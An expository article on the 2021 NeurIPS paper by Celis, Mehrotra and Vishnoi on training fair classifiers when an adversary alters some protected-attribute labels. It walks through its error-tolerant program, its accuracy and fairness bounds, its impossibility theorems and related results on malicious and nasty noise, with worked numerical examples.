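# Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations: the 2021 paper by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi

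## What goes wrong when an adversary changes group labels in the training data?

Fair classification is the part of machine learning concerned with whether automated yes-or-no decisions about people treat different groups comparably. A binary classifier takes facts about a person and outputs 1 or 0 to answer a question such as whether to grant a loan or whether to flag a defendant as likely to reoffend. A learning algorithm chooses the classifier from some allowed class using past cases with known outcomes. Most fairness methods also need the protected attribute of each person in those cases, which is the group label (gender or race, say) with respect to which the classifier should be fair.

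Group labels in training data are often wrong. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2021), Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi asked how to train a fair classifier when an adversary has altered some of these labels in whatever way does the most harm. They gave a training method with proven bounds on accuracy and fairness, and proved that no algorithm can do much better in general.

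### Fairness as a constraint

Each person in the data is a triple (x, y, z): features x, true outcome y (0 or 1), and protected attribute z. The triples come from an unknown true distribution D. A classifier f has an error, Err(f), which is the probability that its prediction for a fresh person from D differs from that person's true outcome. Ordinary classification looks for the f with the smallest error. Fair classification adds a condition:

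minimize Err(f) subject to Ω(f) ≥ τ.

Here Ω is a fairness metric that runs from 0 to 1, and the fairness threshold τ is the lowest value of Ω the user will accept. The solution, f*, is the optimal fair classifier, which can be less accurate than the best unconstrained classifier. All later comparisons are with f*.

The paper's main metric is the statistical rate, which is the lowest share of positive predictions in any group divided by the highest. Suppose a bank has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and its classifier approves 300 and 160 of them. The approval rates are 50% and 40%, so the statistical rate is 0.8. This just meets a threshold of τ = 0.8, which corresponds to the "80% rule" in US employment law.

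Statistical rate does not depend on whether the approvals were correct. The false-positive rate is computed only over people whose true outcome is 0, here those who would default. Suppose the bank approves 20 of the 200 applicants in group A who would default, and 30 of the 150 in group B. The false-positive rates are then 10% and 20%, and their ratio is 0.5. The same classifier does well on one metric and badly on the other. Celis and colleagues leave the choice of metric to the user, and their theory covers a family of metrics that includes both.

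In that family, each group ℓ has a performance q_ℓ(f), the probability of some event E given another event E′ and membership of the group. The fairness metric is the smallest q_ℓ divided by the largest. For statistical rate, E is "the prediction is 1" and E′ is empty. False-positive rate uses the same E, but E′ is "the true outcome is 0". Both performances are linear because E′ does not depend on the classifier. If E′ does depend on the classifier, the performance is linear-fractional. An example is the false-discovery rate, which for the bank is the share of approved applicants who default. Changing the classifier changes both who is approved and how many of them default. The bank's false-discovery rates are 20 out of 300 for one group and 30 out of 160 for the other, a ratio of about 0.36.

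Statistical rate is a ratio, so it is sensitive to small differences between groups when their rates are low. Approval rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point but give a statistical rate of 0.5.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some people record the wrong group on purpose. Celis and colleagues cite a study of Texas highway troopers by the economist Elizabeth Luh. Official reports there compare how often searches of drivers of each race find contraband, and a low rate for Hispanic drivers suggests that troopers search them with little evidence. A biased trooper can raise that rate by recording Hispanic drivers as White when searches of them find nothing.

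Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, analyzed every recorded highway search in the state from 2010 to 2015 and estimated each driver's race from full name and home ZIP code. Drivers who were probably Hispanic were 9% more likely to be recorded as White after a search that found no contraband than after one that did. An earlier version, Luh (2020), in *Not So Black and White*, estimated that over 30% of troopers misrecorded race in this way. Troopers could record race by their own judgment until the broadcaster KXAN exposed the practice in November 2015, after which the department required them to ask drivers. Intent can only be inferred, but an honest mistake about a driver's race should not depend on what the search found. A model in which every label is equally likely to be wrong cannot represent errors like these, which depend on the search's outcome and the trooper's habits.

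Group labels can also be missing or differ between sources. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to Census Bureau data. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients and conflicted with the Census Bureau data for another 8.0%. Some of these conflicts are not errors, because people change how they identify, and about 6% gave different answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Conflicts were least common for White, Black and Asian patients and most common for Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients.

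When labels are missing, analysts often guess them. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), takes the racial breakdown of people with a given surname and uses Bayes' rule to adjust it for where the person lives. Its errors are systematic. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, ran BISG on 10,000 Florida voters with self-reported race on file, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. It correctly identified 86.8% of the White voters and 48.8% of the Black voters, and it was especially likely to misclassify minority voters in richer neighborhoods as White. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found in North Carolina data that the errors varied with the racial makeup and economic conditions of the ZIP code. The errors were also correlated with the part of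 car insurance prices that the control variables left unexplained, so an audit using guessed race could understate or exaggerate a disparity.

Guessing labels from photographs has the same problem. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated why commercial gender classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women. They concluded that the likely cause was features correlated with skin type rather than skin type itself.

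Of these cases, only the one with the troopers involves anyone changing labels on purpose. The argument for assuming an adversary in the other cases too is that a guarantee against the worst pattern of errors covers every other pattern with the same number of errors, so nobody has to work out how the errors arose. The guarantee still requires a bound on the number of errors. BISG mislabeled 31.8% of voters in Dasanaike's Florida sample, which is a large share of labels to let an adversary control, although the sample inflates the figure because it has equal numbers from each group.

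### The η-Hamming adversary

The adversary in the paper can alter at most a fraction η of the training samples, called the perturbation rate. It knows the true distribution D and the learner's algorithm, and it has unlimited computing power.

1. The learner asks for N samples, once.
2. The adversary draws N independent samples from D and looks at all of them.
3. It picks any ηN samples it likes and changes their protected attributes to anything it likes. Features and outcomes stay as they were.
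4. It hands the altered dataset to the learner, who knows η but not which rows changed.

If N = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the adversary can alter up to 200 labels. The η-Hamming model is named after Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two sequences differ, because the true and altered columns of labels differ in at most ηN positions.

The learner trains on the altered data, but the classifier's accuracy and fairness are measured on D, where the group labels are correct. If a classifier does not use the protected attribute to make predictions, changing group labels does not affect its error on the sample. The changes then do harm only through the fairness constraint, which can make the learner reject good classifiers and accept bad ones.

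Celis and colleagues state the goal in the style of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical theory of learning from samples. A learner succeeds with tolerances ε and ν if, given enough samples, it outputs with high probability a classifier f such that

Err(f) − Err(f*) ≤ ε and Ω(f) ≥ τ − ν.

If τ = 0.8 and f* errs on 15% of people, then tolerances of ε = 0.04 and ν = 0.05 require a classifier that errs on at most 19% and has a true fairness of at least 0.75. The learner must meet both bounds for every distribution D and every adversary within the budget. Collecting more data removes sampling error but not the adversary's effect, because the number of labels the adversary can change grows in proportion to N.

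### How this adversary compares with other noise

Earlier work on fairness with wrong group labels mostly assumed stochastic noise, in which errors occur independently at random. Two older models from learning theory give an adversary more freedom. In malicious noise, each sample is marked independently with a fixed probability, and the adversary can replace the marked samples with anything after seeing the whole dataset. In nasty sample noise, the adversary also chooses which samples to corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) brought malicious noise to fair classification in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*.

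| Model | What selects the samples | What may change in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic noise | chance | group label |
| Malicious noise | chance | group label, features and outcome |
| η-Hamming adversary | the adversary | group label |
| Nasty sample noise | the adversary | group label, features and outcome |

Nasty sample noise is at least as strong as each of the others at a comparable rate. The two papers disagree about how malicious noise compares with the η-Hamming model. Celis and colleagues describe malicious noise as weaker than nasty sample noise and therefore weaker than their own model. Konstantinov and Lampert list corruption of protected attributes alone among the weaker adversaries. Neither ranking is right under the definitions, because only the η-Hamming adversary can choose its targets and only the malicious adversary can forge features or outcomes. The claim by Celis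 and colleagues does hold for an extension of their result that covers nasty sample noise.

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, first posted in November 2025, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much an adversary gains by picking its targets in ordinary classification, with no fairness condition. If the learner has unlimited computing time, picking targets roughly doubles the lowest error it can guarantee. Under mild conditions, that error for a deterministic rule is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise, where the adversary can't choose which examples to corrupt, and 2η with nasty noise, where it can. When η is 0.05, these are about 5.3% and 10%.

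For learners that must run in a reasonable time, whether nasty noise is harder to handle than malicious noise depends on whether they must succeed on every distribution or only on one known distribution. If they must succeed on every distribution, any class of functions that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly η of extra error. A malicious adversary can, in effect, only add bad examples to a clean random sample, while a nasty one can also remove good examples, which amounts to changing the distribution. A learner built for every distribution can already handle that change. A learner built for one known distribution lacks this protection, and the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that is efficiently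 learnable with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. This result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert).

Celis and colleagues require success on every distribution and put no limit on computing time, so for accuracy their goal falls on the mild side of this divide. The same reasoning does not cover fairness, because the theorems of Blanc and colleagues are only about error, and a ratio of two small rates can change a lot when an adversary removes a few well-chosen samples.

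### A fair classifier that looks unfair

Celis and colleagues give an example of how far the statistical rate can move. It uses equal-sized groups and a classifier that makes exactly ηN positive predictions in each. With N = 10,000, two groups of 5,000 and η = 0.02, each group receives 200 positive predictions. Both groups therefore have a positive prediction rate of 4%, and the statistical rate is 1.

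The adversary now relabels as group A the 200 people in group B who have positive predictions. Assume the predictions depend only on features, so none of them changes. Group B then appears to have 4,800 members and no positive predictions, group A appears to have 5,200 members and 400 positive predictions, and the measured statistical rate is 0. Relabeling just 24 people, about a quarter of one percent of the data, would push the measured rate below 0.8, so the adversary does not need its whole budget. A learner that enforced the threshold on this data would reject a perfectly fair classifier, which might have been f* itself.

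The adversary can also make an unfair classifier look fair. Suppose a different classifier makes 400 positive predictions in group A and none in group B, so its true statistical rate is 0. Relabeling 200 of those 400 people as group B gives apparent positive prediction rates of 4.2% and 3.8%. The measured statistical rate is then 0.92, so the learner would accept the classifier.

Random errors at the same rate have almost no effect here. If each label in the original example flips with probability 0.02, about four of the 200 positives in each group move to the other group, and the measured rates stay close to 4%. A malicious adversary does an intermediate amount of damage. It can alter only about 200 randomly chosen samples, and about four of these are positives from group B, so it cannot empty that group of positives. But it can make all 200 look like group A members with positive predictions,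 which lowers the measured statistical rate to about 0.5.

The classifier is so easy to misrepresent because it makes so few positive predictions. If it made 2,500 in each group, relabeling 200 of those in group B would lower the measured statistical rate only from 1 to 0.92. The error-tolerant program, the training method that Celis and colleagues propose, therefore requires a minimum share of positive predictions in every group of the altered data, in addition to a fairness constraint.

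## How does the method work, and what does it guarantee?

As the relabeling examples showed, a learner can't simply enforce the fairness threshold τ on the altered data. The error-tolerant program of Celis and colleagues lowers the threshold so that the optimal fair classifier f* still satisfies it, and adds a constraint to exclude classifiers whose fairness is easy to misrepresent by altering the data.

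### The error-tolerant program

Write Ŝ for the altered data. The program is to minimize the error of f on Ŝ, subject to

(a) Ω(f, Ŝ) ≥ τ · ((1 − (η+Δ)/λ) / (1 + (η+Δ)/λ))²

(b) in every group, the counted event makes up at least λ − η − Δ of all samples in Ŝ.

The counted event is the event in the numerator of a group's performance. For statistical rate, this is a positive prediction, so (b) requires each group's positive predictions to make up at least a minimum share of the whole dataset.

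Δ is a small allowance for sampling error, because even a clean sample differs a little from the true distribution D. It can shrink toward 0 as the sample grows, and the formulas below omit it except where shown.

λ needs an assumption: the learner knows some λ > 0 such that, under f*, the counted event has probability at least λ in every group. (This is the probability of being in the group and having the event occur.) Suppose f* is the bank's classifier from the earlier example, which approves 300 applicants from group A and 160 from group B out of 1,000. The probabilities are 0.30 and 0.16, so any λ up to 0.16 is valid. In Celis and colleagues' own illustration, the smallest group is 20% of the population and f* accepts at least half of every group, which makes λ = 0.1 valid.

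The assumption comes from *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), a paper on stochastic noise by Celis, Vishnoi and two co-authors. In that paper, the learner could also set λ to 0. No method can give a useful guarantee against an η-Hamming adversary without the assumption.

The largest possible λ depends on the metric. False-positive rate counts approved applicants who would default. The bank approves 20 of them in group A and 30 in group B, so λ is at most 0.02. A better classifier makes fewer of these mistakes, which lowers the limit on λ, but (b) still requires a minimum number of them in every group. A user could instead compare true-negative rates (the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank rejects), where the counts are 180 and 120 and λ can be as high as 0.12. But this metric is more forgiving, since the same classifier scores 0.89 on it and 0.5 on false-positive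 rate.

### The main theorem and its proof

Suppose the assumption holds, η < λ/2, and the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can split into 0s and 1s in every possible way). Let f_ET be the program's optimal solution. The main theorem is that for any tolerances

ε > 2η and ν > 8ητ/(λ − 2η),

given enough samples and a suitable Δ, with high probability

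Err(f_ET) − Err(f*) ≤ ε and Ω(f_ET) ≥ τ − ν.

The proof starts from a simple fact about averages. If each sample contributes a number between 0 and 1, changing ηN of the N samples moves the average by at most η. Sampling error adds at most Δ, for all classifiers in the class at once, if the sample is large enough for the VC dimension. A classifier's error is an average of this kind. Writing Êrr for error on the altered data,

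Err(f_ET) ≤ Êrr(f_ET) + η + Δ ≤ Êrr(f*) + η + Δ ≤ Err(f*) + 2η + 2Δ.

The middle inequality holds because f_ET has the lowest measured error of any classifier that meets the constraints, and f* also meets them, as the last step of the proof shows.

Fairness is a ratio, so it needs a separate argument. Let a be the probability of the counted event in a group, and b the probability of being among the people over whom the group's performance is computed (for statistical rate, simply the group's share of the population). The group's performance is a/b. Comparing two groups involves two a's and two b's, and the adversary can move each of the four by at most η. If both a's are at least α, the b's are as well, so each of the four changes by a factor between 1 − η/α and 1 + η/α. Two of them sit in the numerator of the comparison and two in the denominator. The fairness metric can therefore change,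 in either direction, by at most the factor

s(α) = ((1 − η/α) / (1 + η/α))².

Celis and colleagues call a classifier s-stable if its true fairness divided by its measured fairness lies between s and 1/s whatever the adversary does. The fair classifier that looked unfair lacked this stability. With 200 positive predictions per group among 10,000 people, α and η were both 0.02, so s was 0.

Every classifier that meets constraint (b) is stable. Its measured probabilities are at least λ − η, and the adversary can have inflated them by at most η. The true probabilities are therefore at least λ − 2η, which makes the classifier s(λ − 2η)-stable.

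The adversary cannot make f* violate the constraints. Its true fairness is at least τ and its true probabilities are at least λ, so its measured fairness is at least τ · s(λ) and its measured probabilities are at least λ − η. Once Δ is included, these are exactly the thresholds in (a) and (b).

Putting this together, every classifier that meets the constraints has a true fairness of at least

τ · s(λ) · s(λ − 2η).

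The factor s(λ) loosens the fairness constraint enough that f* still satisfies it, and s(λ − 2η) accounts for the possible gap between measured and true fairness. Since s(α) ≥ 1 − 4η/α, the product τ · s(λ) · s(λ − 2η) is at least τ(1 − 8η/(λ − 2η)), which is the bound in the theorem.

The proof of fairness doesn't rely on the optimality of f_ET or the assumption about f*, so the fairness guarantee holds for any classifier that meets (a) and (b). Only the accuracy guarantee requires f_ET to be optimal and λ to be valid.

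### What the bounds come to

The table gives the statistical rates for τ = 0.8 and η = 0.01, where the adversary can change one label in a hundred. The value λ = 0.25 fits two groups of equal size when f* accepts half of each, and λ = 0.1 is the paper's own example.

| | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate that (a) requires | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| True rate guaranteed by the theorem | 0.52 | 0 |
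| True rate guaranteed by the product before simplification | 0.57 | 0.32 |

In the paper's illustration, with 1% of labels altered, the theorem's stated lower bound on fairness is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The zero comes from the simplification in the last step. Without it, the proof gives 0.32, which is still well below 0.8. Both figures are worst-case lower bounds, and the classifier the program returns may be much fairer. With 0.1% of labels altered, the stated bound for λ = 0.1 rises to 0.73.

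Although the theorem covers all η below λ/2, its fairness bound is above zero only when η is below λ/10, whatever τ is. The unsimplified product gives an informative bound for η up to λ/3. For statistical rate with p groups, λ can't exceed 1/p, because the groups' positive predictions together can't exceed the whole population. With four groups, the stated bound guarantees nothing once 2.5% of labels are wrong, and the unsimplified product guarantees nothing once 8.3% are. Guessing labels from surnames and addresses got 31.8% wrong in Dasanaike's four-group sample. Guarantees of this kind suit data with few wrong labels, which excludes most imputed data.

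The method accepts a measured rate of 0.54 when the user asked for 0.8 because a stricter threshold could exclude f*, which would void the accuracy guarantee. To be sure of a true rate of 0.8 when λ = 0.25, the user would have to require a measured rate of 0.8/s(0.23), or about 0.95. When λ = 0.1, even a measured rate of 1 guarantees a true rate of only about 0.60.

The required sample size is another theoretical weakness. The proof sets Δ to (λ − 2η)²/96 times the margin by which the tolerances exceed their limits. For λ = 0.25, η = 0.01 and a margin of 0.01, Δ is about 0.0000055. The required sample grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², so the theorem requires tens of billions of samples. The constants are surely loose, and Celis and colleagues used Δ = 0.01 in their experiments. But with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, an allowance that large lowers the guaranteed rate from 0.32 to 0.09.

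The accuracy bound, on the other hand, is often too pessimistic. If the classifiers in the class ignore the protected attribute, relabeling leaves their measured error unchanged, and the two η's in the chain of inequalities disappear, leaving

Err(f_ET) ≤ Err(f*) + 2Δ.

Celis and colleagues keep the 2η even when they assume that classifiers ignore the attribute, though their proof gives a stronger result in that case. The fairness bound does not improve in the same way.

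### Setting λ too high or too low

The learner has to supply λ, which describes a classifier the learner does not have. Suppose again that f* is the bank's classifier, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.16, and that η = 0.01.

If the bank sets λ = 0.2, constraint (b) requires approved applicants from group B to make up 19% of the altered data. For f* the figure is 16%, and the adversary can raise it by at most one point, so f* fails the constraint. The program must instead select a classifier that approves at least 20 more applicants per thousand from group B. The fairness guarantee still holds, but the classifier makes more errors.

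If the bank sets λ = 0.05, f* still qualifies and the accuracy guarantee holds, but so many other classifiers also qualify that the unsimplified fairness floor is only 0.09, compared with 0.47 at λ = 0.16. Celis and colleagues warn that an overly conservative λ can reduce accuracy and an optimistic one can reduce fairness. This is correct only if "conservative" means high, though a cautious reader might take it to mean low.

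The user can guess λ from context, for example from the share of people in each group who repaid past loans. For their experiments with statistical rate, Celis and colleagues describe a cruder rule that sets each group's λ to the group's share of the data. This is the highest possible value, and it is correct only if f* accepts everyone. Taken literally, the rule would force the classifier to accept about 92% of each group when there are two equal groups, η = 0.03 and Δ = 0.01.

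### Tighter and broader versions

The proof gives a looser bound than necessary because it lets the adversary damage all four probabilities in the comparison at once, which a real adversary can't do. Relabeling an approved person from group B as group A lowers the number of approvals in group B, but it also shrinks the group, which partly offsets the change in its approval rate.

A tightened version called ErrTolerant+ takes this into account. The learner supplies a separate λ for each group, along with the probability b for each group under f*. A small side calculation then finds the worst factor s by which an adversary with a total budget of η could lower the measured fairness of f*, and the program requires a measured fairness of τ · s. For two equal groups with half of each accepted and η = 0.01, s is 0.96, where the basic program allows for 0.85. The guarantee becomes

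Ω(f_ET) ≥ τ · (s − 4η/(λ − 2η)),

up to sampling error, with λ now the smallest of the group values. For τ = 0.8 this guarantees a statistical rate of 0.63 instead of 0.52. With groups of 20% and 80%, again with half of each accepted, it guarantees 0.35 where the basic theorem gives 0. The result applies only to classifiers that ignore the protected attribute. It also tightens only the threshold in (a). The gap between measured and true fairness still enters through the looser estimate.

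If a user wants fairness on several metrics, or for both gender and race, the program repeats (a) and (b) for each combination of metric and attribute, and the same bounds hold for all of them together. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the total number of groups. The main drawback is that one λ has to work for every combination, so the rarest counted event determines the guarantee.

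The bounds also hold under nasty sample noise, where the adversary may change features and outcomes too, because the proof relies only on the fact that changing ηN samples moves an average by at most η. The stronger accuracy result for classifiers that ignore the protected attribute does not carry over, since altered features and outcomes affect measured error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies nasty noise without fairness constraints and gives a learner with an error of about 1.5η when some classifier in the class is always right on clean data. The learner has to randomize because deterministic rules cannot get below 2η.

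All of these guarantees concern fairness and accuracy on the true distribution. If the test data is corrupted at the same rate, the measured results can be even worse, with up to 3η of extra error and a fairness loss of up to 12ητ/(λ − 2η). For λ = 0.25 and η = 0.01, an auditor with such data might measure a statistical rate as low as 0.38.

### Solving the program

The program is generally nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In theory, Celis and colleagues avoid this problem with a technique from *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018).

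Constraint (a) is difficult to handle because it limits how far the lowest group performance can fall below the highest, and neither is known in advance. Let τ′ be the threshold in (a), and suppose the lowest performance lies between 0.30 and 0.31. The highest can then be at most 0.31/τ′. Requiring every group's performance to lie between 0.30 and 0.31/τ′ is a convex constraint, at least if a classifier may output probabilities. The method divides the possible values of the lowest performance into narrow intervals, solves one convex program for each, and keeps the solution with the lowest measured error. That solution's error is no higher than that of the original program's optimum, and it misses the threshold in (a) by at most a chosen amount α.

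The method requires solving on the order of 1/(λα) convex programs. For λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that is about 1,000 programs, or about a million with two fairness constraints. The programs are convex in the predictions, treated as probabilities, but not in the weights of a linear classifier, which a solver would usually adjust.

In their experiments, Celis and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, which may miss the optimum. The accuracy guarantee may then fail, but the fairness guarantee still holds if the classifier the solver returns satisfies (a) and (b). The user can check both constraints directly, because they involve only the altered data.

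## Could any algorithm do better?

The error-tolerant program may guarantee much less fairness than the user asks for. To find out how much of this gap is unavoidable, Celis and colleagues proved three limits on what any algorithm can guarantee.

All three proofs construct several true distributions, or "worlds", that the adversary can make look identical by changing at most a fraction η of the labels. Each world has a classifier that is accurate and fair in it, but no single classifier is both in every world. The learner sees the same data whichever world is real, so it outputs the same classifier, which fails in at least one world no matter how much data the learner has. If there are m worlds, then in at least one of them a learner that picks its classifier at random fails with probability at least 1/m.

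Learning theorists call this the method of induced distributions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents it as a standard way to prove that a task cannot be learned from corrupted data. That paper's setting has no fairness constraint, so a classifier can fail only by being inaccurate. With a fairness constraint, it can also fail by being unfair, so the proof needs different worlds.

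### Why the method needs λ

The main theorem assumes a known lower bound λ on the probability of the counted event in every group under f*. Without that assumption, and with a threshold τ between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee both an excess error (Err(f) − Err(f*)) below 1/2 and a fairness loss below τ − 1/2, however small η is. For τ = 0.8, an algorithm that guarantees a true statistical rate above 0.5 cannot also guarantee much better accuracy than a coin toss.

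Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants of three types. Type u applicants would repay, and types v and w would default. Group B has only 100 members, and everyone else is in group A. The three worlds differ in which types the members of group B are:

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4,950 | 4,950 | 100 |
| Group B in world 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Group B in world 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Group B in world 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

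Making one world look like another takes 100 label changes. To make world 2 look like world 1, for example, the adversary relabels 50 people of type w from group B to group A and 50 people of type v from A to B. If η = 0.02, this is half the number of changes it is allowed.

In group A, the classifier has to approve type u and reject type v, or it misclassifies nearly half the population, so it approves about 50% of the group. Group B has three possible types, and the classifier either approves or rejects each one, so it must treat at least two of them the same way. In one of the worlds, group B consists of exactly those two types. The classifier then approves everyone in group B or no one, and the statistical rate is about 0.5 or 0, respectively.

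Each world nevertheless has a good classifier. In worlds 1 and 2, approving type u gives a statistical rate of 0.99 and no errors. In world 3, approving type u in group A and type w in group B gives a rate of 1 and 50 errors. If η is smaller, a smaller group B produces the same failure.

Knowing λ rules out these worlds if λ is large enough relative to η. The main theorem requires η < λ/2. Here f* approves only 50 people in group B, so λ is at most 0.005. The adversary can succeed with only 50 changes, by relabeling people from group A until group B appears to contain 50 of each type, so the example still works when η is only slightly above λ. The error-tolerant program has an informative guarantee for η up to λ/3, but these results do not establish what is possible between λ/3 and λ.

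### The limit on fairness

The second theorem keeps the assumption about λ and sets τ = 1 and λ ≤ 1/4. If an algorithm guarantees a fairness loss below

(η/(10λ)) · (1 − 4λ) − O(η²/λ²),

its excess error can be as high as 1/4 − 2η/5. The main theorem's fairness loss is also of order η/λ, so no algorithm can achieve a smaller order without giving up a lot of accuracy.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and η is just above 0.01, and group B has 2,000 people while group A has 8,000. Most people are of type d, who repay, or type e, who default. There are also three rare types, all of whom repay.

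| | Rare 1 | Rare 2 | Rare 3 | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Group B in world 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| Group B in world 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| Group B in world 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 900 | 900 |

An accurate classifier approves type d and rejects type e in group A, so its approval rate there is between 49.4% and 50.6%. In group B it must approve exactly one of types d and e, or the statistical rate falls below 0.6. That type accounts for 900 approvals, and an approval rate of 50% requires another 100 from the rare types. If the classifier approves two or more rare types in group B, in some world it makes at least 150 of these approvals. If it approves one or none, in some world it makes at most 50. Either way, its approval rate in group B is then at least 2.5 points away from 50%, and the statistical rate is at most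 about 0.96.

For the same λ and η, with τ = 1, the error-tolerant program guarantees a rate of 0.40. The best possible guarantee is between 0.40 and 0.96, a wide range for a result described as optimal up to a constant factor. When λ and η/λ are small, the main theorem allows a fairness loss of about 8η/λ, which is 80 times the limit in the second theorem. Part of this gap is easy to close, because the second theorem's constants correspond to worlds that differ in only η/5 of the population (the paper gives 2η/5, which does not reproduce the constants). Using worlds that differ in almost η, as in the example, raises the limit to about η/(2λ) and reduces the factor from 80 to 16.

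The factor 1 − 4λ is zero when λ = 1/4, which is the case of two equal groups with half of each approved, so the theorem sets no limit on fairness in that case.

### The limit on accuracy

The third theorem, which also assumes τ = 1 and λ ≤ 1/4, shows that no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below η, even if we allow almost any loss of fairness.

Let η = 0.02, and let each group have 5,000 members: 100 of type u, 100 of type w and 4,800 of type v. Everyone of type v repays. In world P, people of type u repay only if they are in group A, and people of type w only if they are in group B. World Q is the reverse. The adversary flips the group label of each person of type u or w with probability 1/2, which takes about 200 changes and so uses its whole budget. After that, in both worlds, half the people of each rare type in each apparent group repay. (The number of flips stays within the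 budget at least half the time, which is enough to defeat a learner that must succeed more often than that.)

P and Q have opposite outcomes for each combination of rare type and group. A classifier that is right about a combination in one world is wrong about it in the other, so its errors in the two worlds total at least 400 people out of 10,000, or 2η. Its error is therefore at least η in at least one world. Yet each world has a classifier that makes no errors and approves 98% of both groups, so the main theorem's bound of 2η is within a factor of two of the best possible.

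### What the three theorems leave out

Both fairness proofs cover only deterministic classifiers, which treat any two people with the same features and group alike. A classifier that tosses a coin for some people can avoid the fairness limits in both examples, though a bank might find it hard to defend deciding loans that way. In the example with 100 people in group B, the bank can approve type u in group A and toss a coin for everyone in group B. The statistical rate is then about 0.99 or higher in all three worlds, with an error of 0.5%. In the example with rare types, approving type d and tossing a coin for the rare types gives both groups an approval rate of exactly 50% in every world, with an error of 1.5%, the same as that of the perfectly fair classifier used in the proof for each world. The limit on accuracy still holds for randomized classifiers, because the expected errors in P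 and Q still add up to 2η.

The theorems also require a class of classifiers that can label a set of 6 points (10 in the second theorem) with 0s and 1s in every possible way. The points are three feature values (five in the second theorem), each paired with both groups. Such a class includes classifiers that treat people with identical features differently because of their group. Celis and colleagues say that common classes such as decision trees and support vector machines qualify. The linear classifiers in their experiments do not, unless the features include interactions with the group. A linear score adds the same amount for membership of group A whatever the other features are, so it cannot favor group A among people of type u and group B among people of type w, as world P requires.

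λ is needed whether or not this condition holds. The first example also applies to linear classifiers, even ones that ignore the group, because in world 3 approving types u and w in both groups is nearly as good as the classifier given above. However, the limit on accuracy does not apply to classifiers that ignore the protected attribute, since the error-tolerant program's excess error then comes only from sampling.

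All three results are for statistical rate, though the same approach could work for other metrics if new worlds were constructed. The limits on fairness and accuracy are proved only for τ = 1, so they do not directly cover a user who follows the 80% rule.

### Limits under malicious noise

Konstantinov and Lampert proved limits for malicious noise, where the adversary can forge randomly chosen samples. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' positive prediction rates, or between their true-positive rates (the share of people with outcome 1 who get a positive prediction). Let r be the smaller group's share of the population. For positive prediction rates, they construct a case in which, with probability at least 1/2, any learner's classifier has an excess error of at least η/(1 − η) and a gap that exceeds the best classifier's by at least

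η / (2r(1 − r)(1 − η)).

For r = 0.1 and η = 0.01, these are about 1% and 5.6 percentage points. If the smaller group is rare enough relative to η, the gap can reach 100 points. In another construction, the learner's classifier is as accurate as possible, but its gap is too large by at least η/(2r), which is 5 points here. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this the more worrying case in practice, because a biased model with good accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time.

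They also give algorithms whose guarantees match these limits up to constants, but the constants are again large. When some classifier is best on both accuracy and fairness, one of their algorithms has an excess error of at most 6η and an excess gap of at most 8η/(r/3 + η), ignoring sampling error. For r = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound on the gap is above 100 points, which is the largest gap possible.

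These results do not conflict with the 2021 theorems, which cover every sufficiently rich class of classifiers. The hard case for malicious noise uses a class of only two classifiers, and its two worlds differ in some people's outcomes, which an η-Hamming adversary cannot change. The two sets of bounds still have a similar form. If a classifier approves a fraction q of each group, a gap of order η/r lowers the statistical rate by order η/(rq), and rq is the largest valid λ.

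*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) allows randomized classifiers and obtains more optimistic results. The learner can use an ordinary classifier most of the time and approve or reject at random the rest of the time, with different probabilities for each group. If both groups must have the same positive prediction rate, the excess error is at most of order η, which is the best possible even without a fairness constraint.

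The proof adjusts f* to correct for the adversary's changes. In a group with share r, the adversary can shift the apparent approval rate by at most η/((1 − η)r + η). The learner cancels this shift by randomly overriding some decisions in that group. A smaller group may need a larger correction, but it has fewer people, so the total increase in error is at most 2η/(1 − η) whatever the group sizes.

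Blum and colleagues require fairness only on the corrupted data, so their classifier can be unfair on the true data. Suppose group B has 500 of 10,000 applicants, f* approves half of each group, and η = 0.02, which lets the adversary corrupt 200 samples. The adversary replaces them with fake members of group B whom f* approves, raising the apparent approval rate in group B to about 64%. The learner lowers this to 50% by randomly rejecting some approved applicants. The true approval rate in group B is then 39%, and the true statistical rate is about 0.78, compared with 1 on the corrupted data.

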